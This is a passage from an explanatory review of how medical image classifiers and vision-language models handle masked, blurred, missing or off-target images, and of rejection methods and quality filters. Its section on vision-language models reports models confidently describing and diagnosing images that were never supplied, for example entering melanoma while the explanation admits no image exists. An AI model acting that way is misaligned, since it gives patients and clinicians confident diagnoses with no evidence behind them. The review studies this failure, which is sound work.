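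Such results also occur within a single dataset, so pooled collections cannot explain all of them. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) used 93,203 X-rays from one dataset, PadChest. Models trained and tested on images with a black rectangle over the lungs reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60. Some of the effusion signal could be real, since the fluid collects outside the lungs and might show beyond the covered area, but this explanation fits pneumonia less well.

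Sourget and colleagues also tested networks trained on complete X-rays. For all five conditions, these networks performed better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. The researchers interpret this as a sign of shortcuts, though the networks may also have done worse on the lung-only images because they hadn't trained on lungs cut out along their edges.

### Eye photographs without the optic disc

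Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it mainly at the optic disc. In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021) covered the disc with a black circle, which they widened in steps from 10% to 60% of the image. They trained a new network for each circle size, using 13,551 photographs from a glaucoma clinic in Leuven, Belgium.

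The AUC was 0.94 on complete photographs, 0.88 with a 30% circle, which covers the disc, and 0.87 with a 60% circle. On REFUGE, a public set of 1,200 photographs, the AUC fell from 0.87 without a circle to 0.80 with the largest circle.

This signal may well come from real disease. The nerve fibres that glaucoma destroys run across the retina to the disc, so the fibre layer also thins farther from the disc. *Deep Learning and Glaucoma Specialists* (2018) lists this thinning and wasting of the tissue beside the disc among the features associated with glaucoma. Doctors can see defects in the layer only after about half of it has gone, even in photographs taken without red light, so a network could plausibly detect changes that they miss. Hemelings and colleagues also mapped which pixels most influenced the output. When the disc was covered, these pixels lay mainly in the areas above and below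 it where the fibre layer is thickest and where glaucoma usually causes damage.

The Leuven photographs do not have the main flaw of the COVID-19 data, because they all came from one clinic and one model of camera. The black circle was also the same size in every image at a given step, so it could not reveal the size of the disc.

Hemelings and colleagues also trained networks to estimate the cup-to-disc ratio, which compares the height of the hollow in the disc with that of the whole disc. With a 60% circle over the test images, a network trained on complete photographs explained 17% of the variation in this ratio, while one trained on covered photographs explained 37%. Training without the target had taught the network to use more information from the rest of the image. For glaucoma the benefit was smaller, at most 0.03 in AUC.

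None of these networks could reject an image. Even if the signal is real, a photograph without the disc is a worse basis for a diagnosis than one with it, and a retake may be better.

### Telling a shortcut from a distant sign of disease

The main alternative explanation for the Leuven result is that the network estimated each patient's age and predicted glaucoma from that. Earlier studies found that retinal photographs contain a lot of information about age, and in the published age table, glaucoma patients account for 3% of those aged 20 to 39 and 82% of those aged 80 or over. Age raises the risk of glaucoma but isn't a sign of it, so a network that relied on age would flag healthy 80-year-olds and miss the disease in young patients.

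Hemelings and colleagues argue that the network made only limited use of age, because its AUC of 0.87 exceeded the correlation of 0.56 between age and glaucoma. But a correlation and an AUC are on different scales and cannot be compared this way. For a fairer comparison, the age table implies that ranking patients by age group alone would give an AUC of about 0.78. Age could therefore account for much of the network's performance, though probably not all of it. Hemelings and colleagues call their evidence "irrefutable", which seems too strong without a test on patients of similar age.

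Researchers could easily test whether age explains the AUC of 0.87 by pairing each glaucoma patient with a healthy patient of the same age and calculating the AUC again. If it stayed near 0.87, age could not be the explanation. The same method works for sex, camera or hospital.

Testing on images from another source is also useful, but the results are harder to interpret because a shortcut can carry over to the new data. The COVID-19 networks failed on a new collection, which exposed the shortcut. The glaucoma networks lost only part of their performance on REFUGE, but glaucoma patients are probably older than healthy people in that dataset too. The skin network with the largest rectangle did as well on Atlas as on ISIC, even though part of its signal came from the rectangle.

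The most direct evidence would be a link between the network's score and a separate measurement of the disease. The Leuven records include nerve fibre layer thickness. If patients of the same age with thinner layers got higher glaucoma scores while the disc was covered, the network would very likely be detecting real damage. The score should also rise as the disease gets worse, but Hemelings and colleagues did not analyse disease stage.

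A second glaucoma experiment had a different result from theirs, but it is weak evidence against a real signal outside the disc. Sourget and colleagues covered the disc in Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 retinal photographs, and got an AUC of 0.58 when the cover followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when it was a rectangle. But Sourget's network reached only 0.68 on complete photographs. It had far fewer images to learn from, and most of its layers stayed fixed during training. A network that detects glaucoma this poorly with the disc in view is unlikely to detect faint thinning elsewhere.

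### Photographs that show only part of the target

In practice, many off-target photographs show only part of the structure. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Network Visualization and Pyramidal Feature Comparison for Ablative Treatability Classification*, trained networks on photographs of the cervix to decide whether doctors could treat a patient by destroying abnormal tissue with heat. Two experts had labelled the photographs, and the researchers kept 1,033 that the experts considered clear cases. This selection did not remove all the incomplete views. A specialist who later reviewed some of the results noticed that several photographs did not show the whole cervix and warned that this could lead to wrong treatment decisions.

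Guo and colleagues did not compare networks trained with and without these photographs, so the size of the photographs' effect is unknown. A simple calculation shows why they could be harmful. Suppose 10% of women have precancer, and each photograph shows half the cervix, so that the abnormal area is in view for half of the women with precancer. Of every 100 women, 5 have a visible abnormality, 5 have one outside the frame, and 90 are healthy. If the training labels come from biopsies, the network minimises its loss by calling a photograph with no visible abnormality "healthy" with about 95% confidence (90 out of 95), which is high enough to pass a 90% threshold.

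The problem is worse if the labels come from experts looking at the same photographs, because the experts may label all 95 women healthy, and the network's confidence then approaches 100%.

A partial view can therefore be enough to confirm a disease but not to rule it out. A single label of "readable" or "unreadable" for the whole photograph does not capture this difference. The system would need to accept a positive diagnosis from a partial view but request another photograph before giving a negative one.

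A network can also score better than chance on a fragment that shows almost nothing. Hemelings and colleagues blackened everything except a spot at the centre of the disc. The spot was 1% as wide as the image, or about five pixels across in the version the network received, yet the AUC for glaucoma was 0.67. Predictions of the cup-to-disc ratio from the same spot explained only 1% of its variation, so the glaucoma network was probably responding to colour or brightness rather than to the shape of the disc.

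### Vision-language models without a usable image

Vision-language models can give a diagnosis without a usable image, as MedGemma did with black images. The tests below used already trained models without retraining them on different images, so the results cannot show that poor training images caused the behaviour. Other possible causes are the wording of the question, general medical knowledge and training to be helpful.

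In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about images that they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image in more than 60% of cases. With extra instructions of the kind often used in evaluations, most models did so in 90–100% of cases. When asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro gave diseases, including melanoma and heart attacks, much more often than normal findings.

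One of their experiments involved training a small language model that cannot process images on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had used patterns in the questions to get the answers, much as the COVID-19 models used the source collection. This shows that a model can learn to answer without an image, but not that the commercial models learned to do so in the same way.

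How often models diagnose a missing image also depends on the prompt and varies widely between models. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three models that an image was attached when it was not, and asked them to fill in a form whose diagnosis field could stay empty. Without any patient details, Claude Opus 4.7 left the field empty every time. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude entered melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it gave no diagnosis in any of 100 runs. GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis in at least some runs for each of the 36 combinations of patient description and image type, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely gave one.

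Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat and asked models 1,852 yes-or-no questions about specific findings. Gemma-4-26B declined 86% of the questions with the cat and 45% of those with noise. It answered "no" to the rest, which is still a diagnosis, so its false acceptance rates were 14% and 55%. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" whatever image it received.

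The same study included a conventional classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each finding. It answered "yes" to 84% of the questions when shown the cat and 77% when shown noise. Each figure comes from a single picture shown repeatedly, so it reflects how many outputs that picture triggered. Other photographs might trigger fewer, but the result shows that an off-target image does not necessarily produce low scores for every disease.

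A model can detect that an image is missing and still give a diagnosis. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the written explanation mentioned that there was no image. Software that read only the diagnosis field would have recorded melanoma, while a person reading the explanation might have counted the answer as a refusal. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model received a blank image with 60 questions from an Italian medical exam. It pointed out the blank image in 35 cases but abstained in only 4 to 6.

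Some exam questions can reasonably be answered without the image because the text describes the case. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o refused to interpret a missing endoscopy image but correctly diagnosed a skin condition whose typical features were described in the question. A fair count of false acceptances would have to leave out questions that can be answered from the text alone.

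Models also have trouble detecting when only the diseased part of an image is missing. *DrVD-Bench* (2025) tested whether models could detect that a lesion had been erased from a CT scan. OpenAI's o3 was right 19% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, both worse than guessing, although they scored 52% and 71% on CT diagnosis.

Questioning the model's answer does not reveal whether it used the image. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, when researchers expressed doubt without giving a reason, the model changed 62.5% of its answers based on real images and 51.8% of those based on blank ones, so if anything it was more likely to keep a diagnosis based on a blank image.

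## Experiments that train a model to reject poor or off-target images

When researchers covered the lungs or a skin lesion and kept the diagnosis as the label, networks learned to diagnose the covered images. Developers can instead teach a model to reject bad images by training it on examples with a label that means "no diagnosis". This works very well for X-rays of the wrong body part. There is less evidence for blurred or dark images of the right body part, and most of it concerns uncertainty scores and separate quality filters.

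### In-distribution voting on chest X-rays

Wollek and colleagues trained CheXnet, a widely used chest X-ray classifier, on 78,468 chest X-rays. They then tested whether it could separate new chest X-rays from X-rays of other body parts in three public collections: IRMA (many body parts), MURA (the arm from shoulder to fingers), and Bone Age (children's hands). Here, AUC is the chance that a random chest X-ray gets a higher acceptance score than a random off-target image. CheXnet's AUC was 0.5 on all three collections, no better than chance.

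The standard classifier has no way to reject an image, so it accepted everything, and its false acceptance rate was 100%. Its outputs did differ somewhat between chests and other body parts, however. When the researchers used the highest raw score as the acceptance score, a method called MaxLogit, the AUC averaged 0.726. That is a fairer starting point than 0.5 for judging their own method, in-distribution voting, which works as follows:

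1. Give the network 15 separate outputs, one for each of 14 findings and one for "no finding". A healthy chest X-ray has a target of 1 for "no finding" and 0 for the rest.
2. Add off-target images to the training set, with a target of 0 for all 15 outputs.
3. Choose a threshold for each output, using validation images of both kinds.
4. Count every output above its threshold as a vote that a new image is a chest X-ray. Accept the image if there is at least one vote, and reject it if there are none.

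Suppose every threshold is 0.2. An image of a healthy chest might score 0.7 for "no finding", which is enough to be accepted. A knee image whose highest output is 0.03 gets no votes.

The table gives the AUC for separating chest X-rays from each collection, and the classifier's average AUC for detecting chest findings. ImageNet is a large collection of everyday photographs. Each voting model trained on 3,088 off-target images.

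| Method and off-target training images | IRMA | MURA | Bone Age | Chest findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit, none | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.830 |
| Mahalanobis distance, none | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.830 |
| Voting, ImageNet | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.824 |
| Voting, IRMA | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.827 |
| Voting, ImageNet and IRMA | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.833 |

The best version averaged 0.999, with no loss of accuracy on chest findings. But with 217,818 off-target photographs, nearly three times the number of chest X-rays, the AUC for chest findings fell to 0.802.

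The label on the added images was probably essential. If staff had labeled the same knee X-rays with the patients' lung diagnoses, training would have rewarded the network for finding lung disease in knees. Wollek and colleagues did not train that version, so the evidence for the label's role comes from comparing their result with the covered-lung experiments.

It is less clear how the voting model would treat chest X-rays from a new hospital. All the chest X-rays in the study came from one dataset and all the off-target images from others, so the network could have learned to recognise the dataset as well as the body part. The researchers removed nearly 5,000 images from IRMA to exclude its chest X-rays. Testing the model on those images would have shown how often it wrongly rejects chest X-rays from an unfamiliar source.

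### Distance from the training images

The Mahalanobis method averaged 0.982 without seeing any off-target images in training. It uses the list of numbers $f$ that a network computes just before its final scores. For each class $k$, the method finds the average list $\mu_k$ among the training images, and measures how far a new image lies from it:

$$d_k=\sqrt{(f-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_k)}$$

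The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. If they vary independently, a difference of 3 counts as 3 for a number with a standard deviation of 1, but only as 0.3 for one with a standard deviation of 10. The method rejects an image if it is far from every class.

For images of hands and knees, then, a developer gains little from collecting off-target training images. But a distance method, like other detectors of unfamiliar images, would probably miss new blurred X-rays if the training set already contained many.

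### Bad images that resemble the training data

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, compared many detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and slides of lymph-node tissue. They sorted the images to reject into three categories:

- Unrelated images, such as a wrist X-ray or a photograph of a cat given to a chest classifier.
- Incorrectly prepared images, such as a blurred X-ray, one with poor contrast or one taken from the wrong side.
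- Images that the training data left out, such as those showing a disease that the classifier never saw.

The researchers set each detector's threshold on some kinds of bad image and, where they had enough datasets, tested it on others. With chest classifiers, for example, they divided the unrelated images into 14 groups, used three for tuning and tested on the rest. For chest and retinal classifiers, many detectors were adequate at flagging unrelated and incorrectly prepared images. But no detector was significantly better than chance at flagging chest X-rays that showed a disease unseen in training (an enlarged heart, nodules, masses or air around the lung).

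Sharp X-rays of unfamiliar diseases looked so much like the training images that the detectors' scores for the two groups overlapped. The same failure could occur with unreadable chest X-rays, which could resemble the training images just as closely.

The better results for "incorrectly prepared" images are weaker evidence about blur than the name suggests. For chest X-rays, the researchers used side views, other body positions and X-rays of children, all of which can be sharp. For the retina, they used bad photographs from a small collection called DRIMDB. The images to accept came from EyePACS, which used different cameras, and did not include DRIMDB's good photographs. A detector could therefore have succeeded by recognising which collection a photograph came from.

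The best method on average, and one of the simplest, was a binary classifier trained on the diagnostic network's internal features to separate acceptable images from labelled examples of bad ones. Cao and colleagues suspect it did well because its training examples came from several datasets.

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) criticise this benchmark for covering only basic methods and often relying on a single dataset of bad images. They used 14 medical datasets to test 24 detectors that require no retraining. In one test, a network learned to identify surgical instruments in video frames without smoke, and the detectors had to flag frames with medium or heavy smoke. Smoke hides part of the picture, so a smoky frame is closer to a poor-quality image than a cat photograph is. But the smoke grades don't show whether an instrument was still recognisable, and flagging a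 frame where it was would be a false rejection.

In both benchmarks, results on everyday photographs were a poor guide to results on medical images. Cao and colleagues' ranking of methods was almost the reverse of the ranking in an earlier study of everyday photographs.

### One reject class or many

*Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) describes a Google experiment that compared a single reject class with a more detailed method. The classifier had to recognise 26 common skin conditions and withhold a diagnosis for rare ones. The researchers divided 199 rare conditions between training (68), validation (66) and testing (65), so none of the rare conditions in the test had appeared in training.

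The detailed method, which uses a hierarchical outlier loss, gives each of the 68 rare training conditions its own output. The rejection score is the sum of their probabilities:

$$p_{\text{out}}=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{rare}}p_k$$

The network trains on two losses at once, the ordinary cross-entropy for the exact condition and a group loss for whether the condition is rare or common. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is the total probability the network gives to rare conditions, the group loss is $-\ln p_{\text{out}}$ for a rare condition and $-\ln(1-p_{\text{out}})$ for a common one. Suppose the network gives the correct rare condition a probability of 0.1 and the other rare conditions 0.7 in total. The cross-entropy is 2.30, but the group loss is only 0.22 because $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.8. The group loss therefore rewards the network for placing an image among the rare conditions even when it doesn't identify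 the exact one.

The AUC for separating rare from common conditions was 0.756 with a single reject class and 0.794 with the hierarchical loss. The researchers repeated the comparison with four differently pretrained networks, and the hierarchical loss was ahead by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points each time. This consistency is encouraging, but at an AUC of 0.794 the model still ranks a rare and a common case in the wrong order about one time in five.

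These outliers were skin conditions absent from the training data, not bad photographs. A dermatologist could probably diagnose many of them from the same image, and the model should withhold a diagnosis only because the right one is not on its list. The experiment shows that the design of the reject label affects how well the model rejects such outliers, but not how either version would handle a blurred photograph of a condition on the list, such as melanoma.

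### Uncertainty on poor retinal photographs

Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2019), in *DR|GRADUATE*, tested poor quality more directly. Their network estimates a retinopathy grade $\hat y$ between 0 (healthy) and 4 (most severe), along with an uncertainty $u$. It converts the two into a probability for each grade $c$:

$$p_c\propto\exp\left(-\frac{(c-\hat y)^2}{2u}\right)$$

A larger $u$ spreads the probability over more grades. For an estimate of exactly 2, the confidence is 72% at $u=0.30$ and 46% at $u=0.75$. The training loss also penalizes high $u$, so raising $u$ reduces the total loss only when the network would otherwise risk a confident mistake.

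Araújo and colleagues measured those two values of $u$ as the averages for good and bad photographs in DRIMDB. The 125 good photographs averaged 0.30 (standard deviation 0.12), and the 69 bad ones averaged 0.75 (standard deviation 0.22). If the values in each group followed a bell curve, rejecting every image with an uncertainty above 0.5 would wrongly accept about 13% of the bad photographs and wrongly reject about 5% of the good ones. The researchers did not report these rates.

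Araújo and colleagues trained their network on about 35,000 EyePACS photographs of every quality, none with a reject label. The result does not necessarily contradict the argument that such training produces confident guesses, because that argument depends on one diagnosis dominating the unreadable images. The researchers showed the network the rarer disease grades more often than they occur, so the labels on unreadable images were probably more mixed than in the original data, which would favour high uncertainty.

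DRIMDB is also an easy test, because its photographs are either clearly good or clearly bad. The gap was smaller in two other collections. One has 18 pairs of sharp and less sharp photographs of the same eyes. The researchers judged most of the less sharp ones still good enough for a diagnosis, so lower uncertainty is the right result for those.

When the researchers artificially blurred photographs, the network's uncertainty tended to rise with the blur, but reducing the contrast had no such effect. They attribute the difference to training, when they had randomly changed the images' brightness and contrast while keeping the diagnosis as the label. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on a defect can stop it from raising uncertainty. The lack of a rise may be harmless, because an image with reduced contrast still contains most of its information. No expert judged when the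 altered photographs became unreadable, so we cannot tell whether the network should have become less certain.

The network's average uncertainty was higher for off-target images (colonoscopy, skin, cataract surgery and breast tissue) than for retinal photographs. Breast tissue images had the average closest to that of retinal photographs, even though they look nothing like an eye. Araújo and colleagues suggest that the small dark cell nuclei resemble the spots that the network uses to grade retinopathy.

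Recent studies of low-confidence rejection have mostly not measured whether models reject poor or off-target images. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) let several systems withhold a diagnosis on eye photographs from two outside collections. It ranked the images by confidence and tracked the error rate as more of them were accepted. For the best system, which combined several networks, this error rate averaged about four percentage points above that of a perfect ranking. The result shows how well low confidence identifies wrong answers. "Data quality" in the title refers to duplicates and conflicting labels, so the study does not measure whether the systems accept unreadable photographs.

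"Rejection" can also refer to a step used only during training. *Enhancing Reliability of Medical Image Diagnosis through Top-rank Learning with Rejection Module* (Ji, Bise and Uchida, 2025) gave less weight to unusual training images in a retinopathy dataset, but the finished model does not reject any images. The share of positive images that the model ranked above every negative one rose from 0.481 to 0.499, a gain much smaller than the variation between test rounds.

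### Where to set a filter's threshold

A developer can leave the diagnostic classifier unchanged and train a separate filter on quality labels. Zhou, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *AutoMorph*, built one for software that measures blood vessels in retinal photographs. They trained eight networks on different parts of the EyeQ training set, counting photographs labelled "good" or "usable" as readable. The filter accepts a photograph only if the average probability of being readable is at least 0.75 and the standard deviation across the eight networks is at most 0.1. It rejects two photographs in the paper that a filter with a 50% cut-off would have accepted, one with an average of 0.619 and another with a standard deviation of 0.191.

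On the EyeQ test set, the two thresholds reduced acceptance of unreadable photographs by 76.2% but also increased refusals of readable ones. Part of this is the trade-off any filter makes when its cut-off is stricter. The limit on disagreement might offer more than this trade-off by catching photographs on which the networks differ, but Zhou and colleagues do not report its effect separately.

On 4,105 photographs from a Chinese dataset, the filter rejected every unreadable image and 11% of the readable ones. Only 60% of its rejections were correct. By these figures, about 580 photographs were unreadable, and the filter also rejected about 390 readable ones. That may be acceptable for a research project with plenty of photographs. A clinic would have to retake those 390, so it might prefer a less strict threshold.

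*CLAIRE-DSA* (2025) shows that a filter can label image quality well and still discard many usable images. Its filter checks X-ray images of stroke patients' blood vessels for nine properties, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98. When a second program outlined structures in the images, filtering raised its success rate from 42% to 69%. But the filter kept only 62% of the images that the second program would have processed correctly.

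If these figures describe the same images, the filter would keep about 38 of every 100, made up of 26 of the 42 usable images and 12 of the 58 on which the program fails. It would reject the other 16 usable images. The study attributes the loss of usable images mainly to the choice of properties to filter on. Even an accurate quality label can be the wrong reason to reject an image if the defect does not affect the task.

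### When the poor images are familiar

Wundram, Fischer and colleagues (2024) studied networks that trace blood vessels in retinal photographs in *Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control*. They used FIVES, a dataset of 800 photographs whose training set included low-quality images similar to those in the test set. Most of the badly traced photographs were of low quality. The researchers expected detectors of unfamiliar images to miss these photographs because the training set contained similar ones. They did not run such a detector, but their prediction agrees with the density calculation for blurred training images. They also noted that a quality filter would reject some poor photographs that the network traced well.

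Their alternative is to predict how good each tracing will be. The measure is the Dice score, which is 1 when the traced vessels match an expert's tracing exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. The method has four steps:

1. Produce many plausible tracings of the same photograph and estimate a Dice score for each from the network's own probabilities.
2. Record the overall estimate $\hat y$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the individual estimates.
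3. On separate calibration photographs with known Dice scores $y$, calculate $|y-\hat y|/\sigma$. Choose a value $q$ that is large enough to cover about 90% of the results. With 40 calibration photographs, this is the 37th smallest.
4. For a new photograph, predict a range from $\hat y-q\sigma$ to $\hat y+q\sigma$.

A clinic could then reject any photograph whose range extends below 0.8, for example. If $q=2$ and the estimate is 0.88, a photograph with $\sigma=0.02$ has a range of 0.84 to 0.92, so the clinic would accept it. With $\sigma=0.06$, the range is 0.76 to 1.00, and the clinic would reject the photograph.

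The best of five versions had an average error of 0.027 and reached the intended 90% coverage. Its ranges for the worst photographs were wide and consistently contained the true score. This is reassuring because the method guarantees only the overall rate. If one photograph in ten were poor, the ranges could miss the true score for every poor photograph and still reach 90% coverage overall.

The guarantee also requires new photographs to resemble the calibration ones, so it does not cover new kinds of defect. Applying it to unreadable images in diagnosis would be harder. An expert had traced the vessels in every FIVES photograph, so few of them can have been completely unreadable. A method that predicts correctness would also count a lucky guess on an unreadable image as a success.

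### Does rejection carry over to new kinds of bad image?

Developers can't collect every kind of bad image in advance, but *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) suggests they may not need to. It trained networks on normal data and a set of outliers, and reported that the networks also became better at detecting outliers from other sources. "Outlier exposure" is now the usual name for this kind of training, and in-distribution voting is a version of it.

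*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) is much less optimistic, concluding that a reject class works only when the training outliers are very similar to the test outliers. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its reject class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

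The chest X-ray results fall between these positions. When Wollek and colleagues used only images of children's hands as off-target training data, the AUC was 1.00 on other hands but 0.71 on IRMA's mixture of body parts. Training on everyday photographs gave a higher AUC on that mixture, 0.938, even though photographs look less like X-rays than the hand images do. This is probably because the photographs are far more varied. IRMA is varied and consists of X-rays, and training on it gave an AUC of at least 0.996 on all three collections.

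The variety of outlier images used in training may matter more than their number. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski (2022) reached an AUC of 0.793 on a test with everyday photographs using a single well-chosen outlier for training. Methods that model only the normal class depended less on which outlier was used. Developers cannot know whether an outlier is well chosen until they have tested it on the images that the model should reject.

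Outlier exposure can also make a model worse at reading poor images. In the 2025 study, a network trained with outlier exposure on small everyday photographs was over 10% less accurate than a network with standard training when tested on altered photographs of familiar objects. Poor but readable medical images are also altered versions of familiar ones. Wollek and colleagues found almost no drop in performance on ordinary chest X-rays, but they did not test the model on blurred ones.

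There is good reason to doubt that training a model to reject off-target images also teaches it to reject unreadable ones. In the dataset that Wollek and colleagues used, 46% of the chest X-rays are labelled "no finding". If the unreadable ones have the same mix of labels, the "no finding" output that minimises loss for them is about 0.46, compared with 0 for a knee image. A threshold low enough to accept most healthy chests would probably accept the unreadable X-rays too. Training on knee images doesn't change this, because unreadable chest X-rays keep their ordinary labels. The code for in-distribution voting is public, so anyone with a set of chest X-rays that radiologists had judged unreadable could test this.

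## Tests of finished models at separate quality levels

Retraining a model on different images is slow and requires the original training data. Many researchers instead take a finished diagnostic classifier, sort the test images by quality and measure its performance at each level. This shows how far accuracy falls on real low-quality images and which defects cause the largest losses. It rarely shows whether a model rejects the images it should, because most of the classifiers in these tests must output a diagnosis for every image.

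### How one overall figure hides a failure

Ultra-widefield cameras photograph about 200 degrees of the inside of the eye, compared with about 45 degrees for an ordinary retinal camera. In *Deep learning from “passive feeding” to “selective eating” of real-world data*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2020) tested three classifiers on such photographs. One detects glaucoma damage to the optic nerve, another fatty leaks and deposits in the retina, and the third thin patches and tears near the retina's edge. The researchers had trained all three only on good photographs. They tested them on every photograph, good or poor, from two hospitals, in Guangzhou and Inner Mongolia, and took the true diagnosis for the poor ones from medical records.

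Over all 1,532 photographs from Guangzhou, the glaucoma classifier had a sensitivity of 88.6%. On good photographs its sensitivity was 98.1%, and on poor ones it was 52.2%. Glaucoma was present in 258 of the good photographs and 67 of the poor ones, so the overall figure is

$$\frac{0.981\times258+0.522\times67}{258+67}=\frac{253+35}{325}=88.6\%$$

The classifier missed 5 cases in good photographs and 32 in poor ones. Poor photographs made up 16% of the test set but accounted for 86% of the missed cases.

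The same classifier's overall sensitivity also depends on the share of poor photographs, which varies with who takes them. It would be 95.8% if 5% of the glaucoma cases had poor photographs and 75.2% if half of them did.

A negative result was less reliable for patients whose photographs were poor. Among good photographs that the classifier called free of glaucoma, 5 of 1,002 (0.5%) came from eyes with the disease, compared with 32 of 190 (16.8%) among poor ones. Of all poor photographs, 27.7% came from eyes with glaucoma, so a negative result lowered the probability of glaucoma but left it high.

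The other four tests gave similar results for sensitivity:

| Condition and hospital | Disease rate, good / poor | Sensitivity, good / poor | Specificity, good / poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, Guangzhou | 20.0% / 27.7% | 98.1% / 52.2% | 96.6% / 90.3% |
| Leaks and deposits, Guangzhou | 18.1% / 25.2% | 94.9% / 67.2% | 95.1% / 87.9% |
| Glaucoma, Inner Mongolia | 11.6% / 23.3% | 98.0% / 58.1% | 98.5% / 92.6% |
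| Leaks and deposits, Inner Mongolia | 7.2% / 24.6% | 95.8% / 59.0% | 98.0% / 90.0% |
| Thin patches and tears, Inner Mongolia | 5.9% / 14.2% | 96.2% / 53.3% | 97.6% / 67.3% |

(The paper prints 8.4% for glaucoma in good photographs from Inner Mongolia, but its own counts, 306 of 2,643, give 11.6%.)

Disease was more common among the poor photographs in all five comparisons, just as severe retinopathy was in EyeQ. Li and colleagues suggest that patients with retinal disease have trouble looking steadily at the camera's target.

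The classifier for thin patches and tears had a specificity 30 points lower on poor photographs than on good ones, compared with a drop of 6 to 8 points in the other tests. Among photographs without the condition, it raised false alarms on 89 of 272 poor ones and 60 of 2,487 good ones. Its flags were correct 71% of the time on good photographs and 21% of the time on poor ones. The researchers don't explain the larger drop, but one possible reason is that these defects lie near the edge of the retina, where an eyelid is most likely to intrude on the picture.

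Some of the poor photographs were still readable. Specialists graded a photograph as poor if more than a third of the retina was hidden, if more than half the macula was hidden or its vessels were invisible, or if the vessels around the optic disc were invisible. A photograph with a hidden macula can still show the disc clearly enough to detect glaucoma. The 52.2% sensitivity could therefore be an average of high sensitivity on readable photographs and low sensitivity on unreadable ones. The classifier's sensitivity would be about 52% if just under half of the poor glaucoma photographs were readable, it did as well on those as on good photographs, and it flagged the rest only as often as it flagged poor photographs of eyes without glaucoma. The published figures are not enough to distinguish this from a general loss of accuracy on every poor photograph.

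### What a filter changes for the patients

Li and colleagues also built a quality filter, using 40,562 photographs that three specialists had graded as good or poor. The specialists disagreed about only 679 of them. The filter wrongly accepted 3.1% of poor photographs in a new set from the original sources, 4.4% in a set from Guangzhou and 3.4% in a set from Inner Mongolia. It wrongly rejected 3.4%, 2.1% and 1.2% of good photographs in the same three sets.

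The researchers report that filtering significantly improved the diagnostic classifiers, raising the sensitivity for glaucoma in Guangzhou from 88.6% to 98.1%. Their "with filter" figures match the specialists' count of good photographs, so they seem to assume a filter that agrees with the specialists on every photograph. The real filter would have let through about 11 poor photographs, which would have changed the result only slightly.

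The larger issue is that the filter does not diagnose anyone. Its benefit depends on what the clinic does with the photographs it removes, as the Guangzhou counts show if the filter is perfect:

| Handling of the 242 poor photographs | Glaucoma cases found or referred (of 325) | Photographs without glaucoma sent for referral (of 1,207) |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier diagnoses them | 288 | 52 |
| The filter removes them and nobody follows up | 253 | 35 |
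| The filter removes them and the clinic refers every patient | 320 | 210 |

Filtering without follow-up finds fewer cases than not filtering, even though the published sensitivity rises by almost ten points. Referring everyone whose photograph is rejected finds nearly all the cases but sends four times as many photographs without glaucoma to a specialist. Li and colleagues recommend retaking a poor photograph first and referring the patient only if the new one is also poor, which should reduce that number. They acknowledge the burden of unnecessary referrals and that the photographer can't learn from the filter what went wrong.

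### Which defects do the most damage

*DeepMonitoring* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later study with the same first author, addressed that last problem in phone photographs of the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The team built a filter that identifies the defect, so that an app can prompt the user to open the eye wider or find better light. They also measured how much each defect affected an existing classifier, which sorts photographs into keratitis (inflammation of the cornea), other corneal abnormalities and normal corneas. The classifier's developers had excluded low-quality images from its training.

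The researchers chose 60 photographs for each defect, 20 from each of three diagnostic categories, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right a third of the time.

| Defect | Definition | Correct, of 60 | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | Glare makes over a fifth of the cornea unclear | 41 | 68.3% (56.6–80.1%) |
| Underexposed | Darkness makes over a fifth of the cornea unclear | 36 | 60.0% (47.6–72.4%) |
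| Out of focus | The focus is not on the cornea | 34 | 56.7% (44.1–69.2%) |
| Eye turned away | Over a fifth of the cornea is indistinct because of its position | 29 | 48.3% (35.7–61.0%) |
| Cornea partly covered | Eyelids hide over a fifth of the cornea | 24 | 40.0% (27.6–52.4%) |

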